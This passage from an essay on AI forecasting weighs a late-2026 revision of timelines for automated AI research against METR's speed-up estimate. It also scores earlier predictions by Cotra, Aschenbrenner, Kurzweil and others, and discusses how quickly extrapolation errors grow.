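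The group was surprised again in November 2026, this time because progress was faster than expected. METR had guessed that about 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

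All the forecasters in the group now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date in the second half of 2027. A version of their model in which AI speeds up its own development, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The forecast therefore depends less on the assumption that progress will accelerate further than on METR's estimate of the current rate.

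That estimate is weak support for such a large revision because it covers only one company, and METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Staff reports don't make up for this weakness. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the company's progress had only about doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates.

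### Older predictions

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when people could afford to train transformative AI combined estimates of spending, the price of computation and improvements in algorithms. A retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that she had been close on spending and price, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she expected. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. Her estimate for algorithms came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

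Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of forecasts about AI in 2025. Forecasters expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided or too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

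Kurzweil's predictions are old enough to be scored more completely. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasting at Oxford, checked ten of the predictions for 2009 and judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. Volunteers then assessed a larger set and judged about half right and half wrong.

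Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers who had answered an online appeal judged them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers often disagreed about how to judge vaguer statements, but they all rejected Kurzweil's claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes.

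The score provides little direct evidence about doubling times, because most of the statements are about products and habits. For example, computers could become fast enough for realistic virtual reality without people wanting to spend all day using it. His forecast of how much computation $1,000 would buy in 2023 is a better test of his law, and it was also much too high.

### How far a good score reaches

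Short extrapolations of AI spending, the price of computation and METR's time horizon have all been fairly accurate. This supports extending a measured series by a year or two, but errors grow quickly over longer periods. If a quantity doubles every five months and a forecaster assumes four, the forecast is 1.5 times too high after one year, 8 times too high after five and about 4,000 times too high after twenty, even if the real doubling time never changes. The 1960 population formula stayed roughly right for three decades before it failed.

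Accurate forecasts about AI also can't establish whether the economy will accelerate. *AI 2027* could be right about AI research while the economists Karger surveyed are right that growth will stay below 4%. Roodman's date of 2047 and most of Hanson's dates for a new growth mode can't be scored yet because they are still in the future.

The economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 can be checked in 2030, but their median growth forecast under rapid AI progress is only 0.8 percentage points above their overall forecast. An ordinary boom or recession can change a five-year average by that much, so the growth figures alone could not show whether the economists were right about the effects of rapid AI progress.
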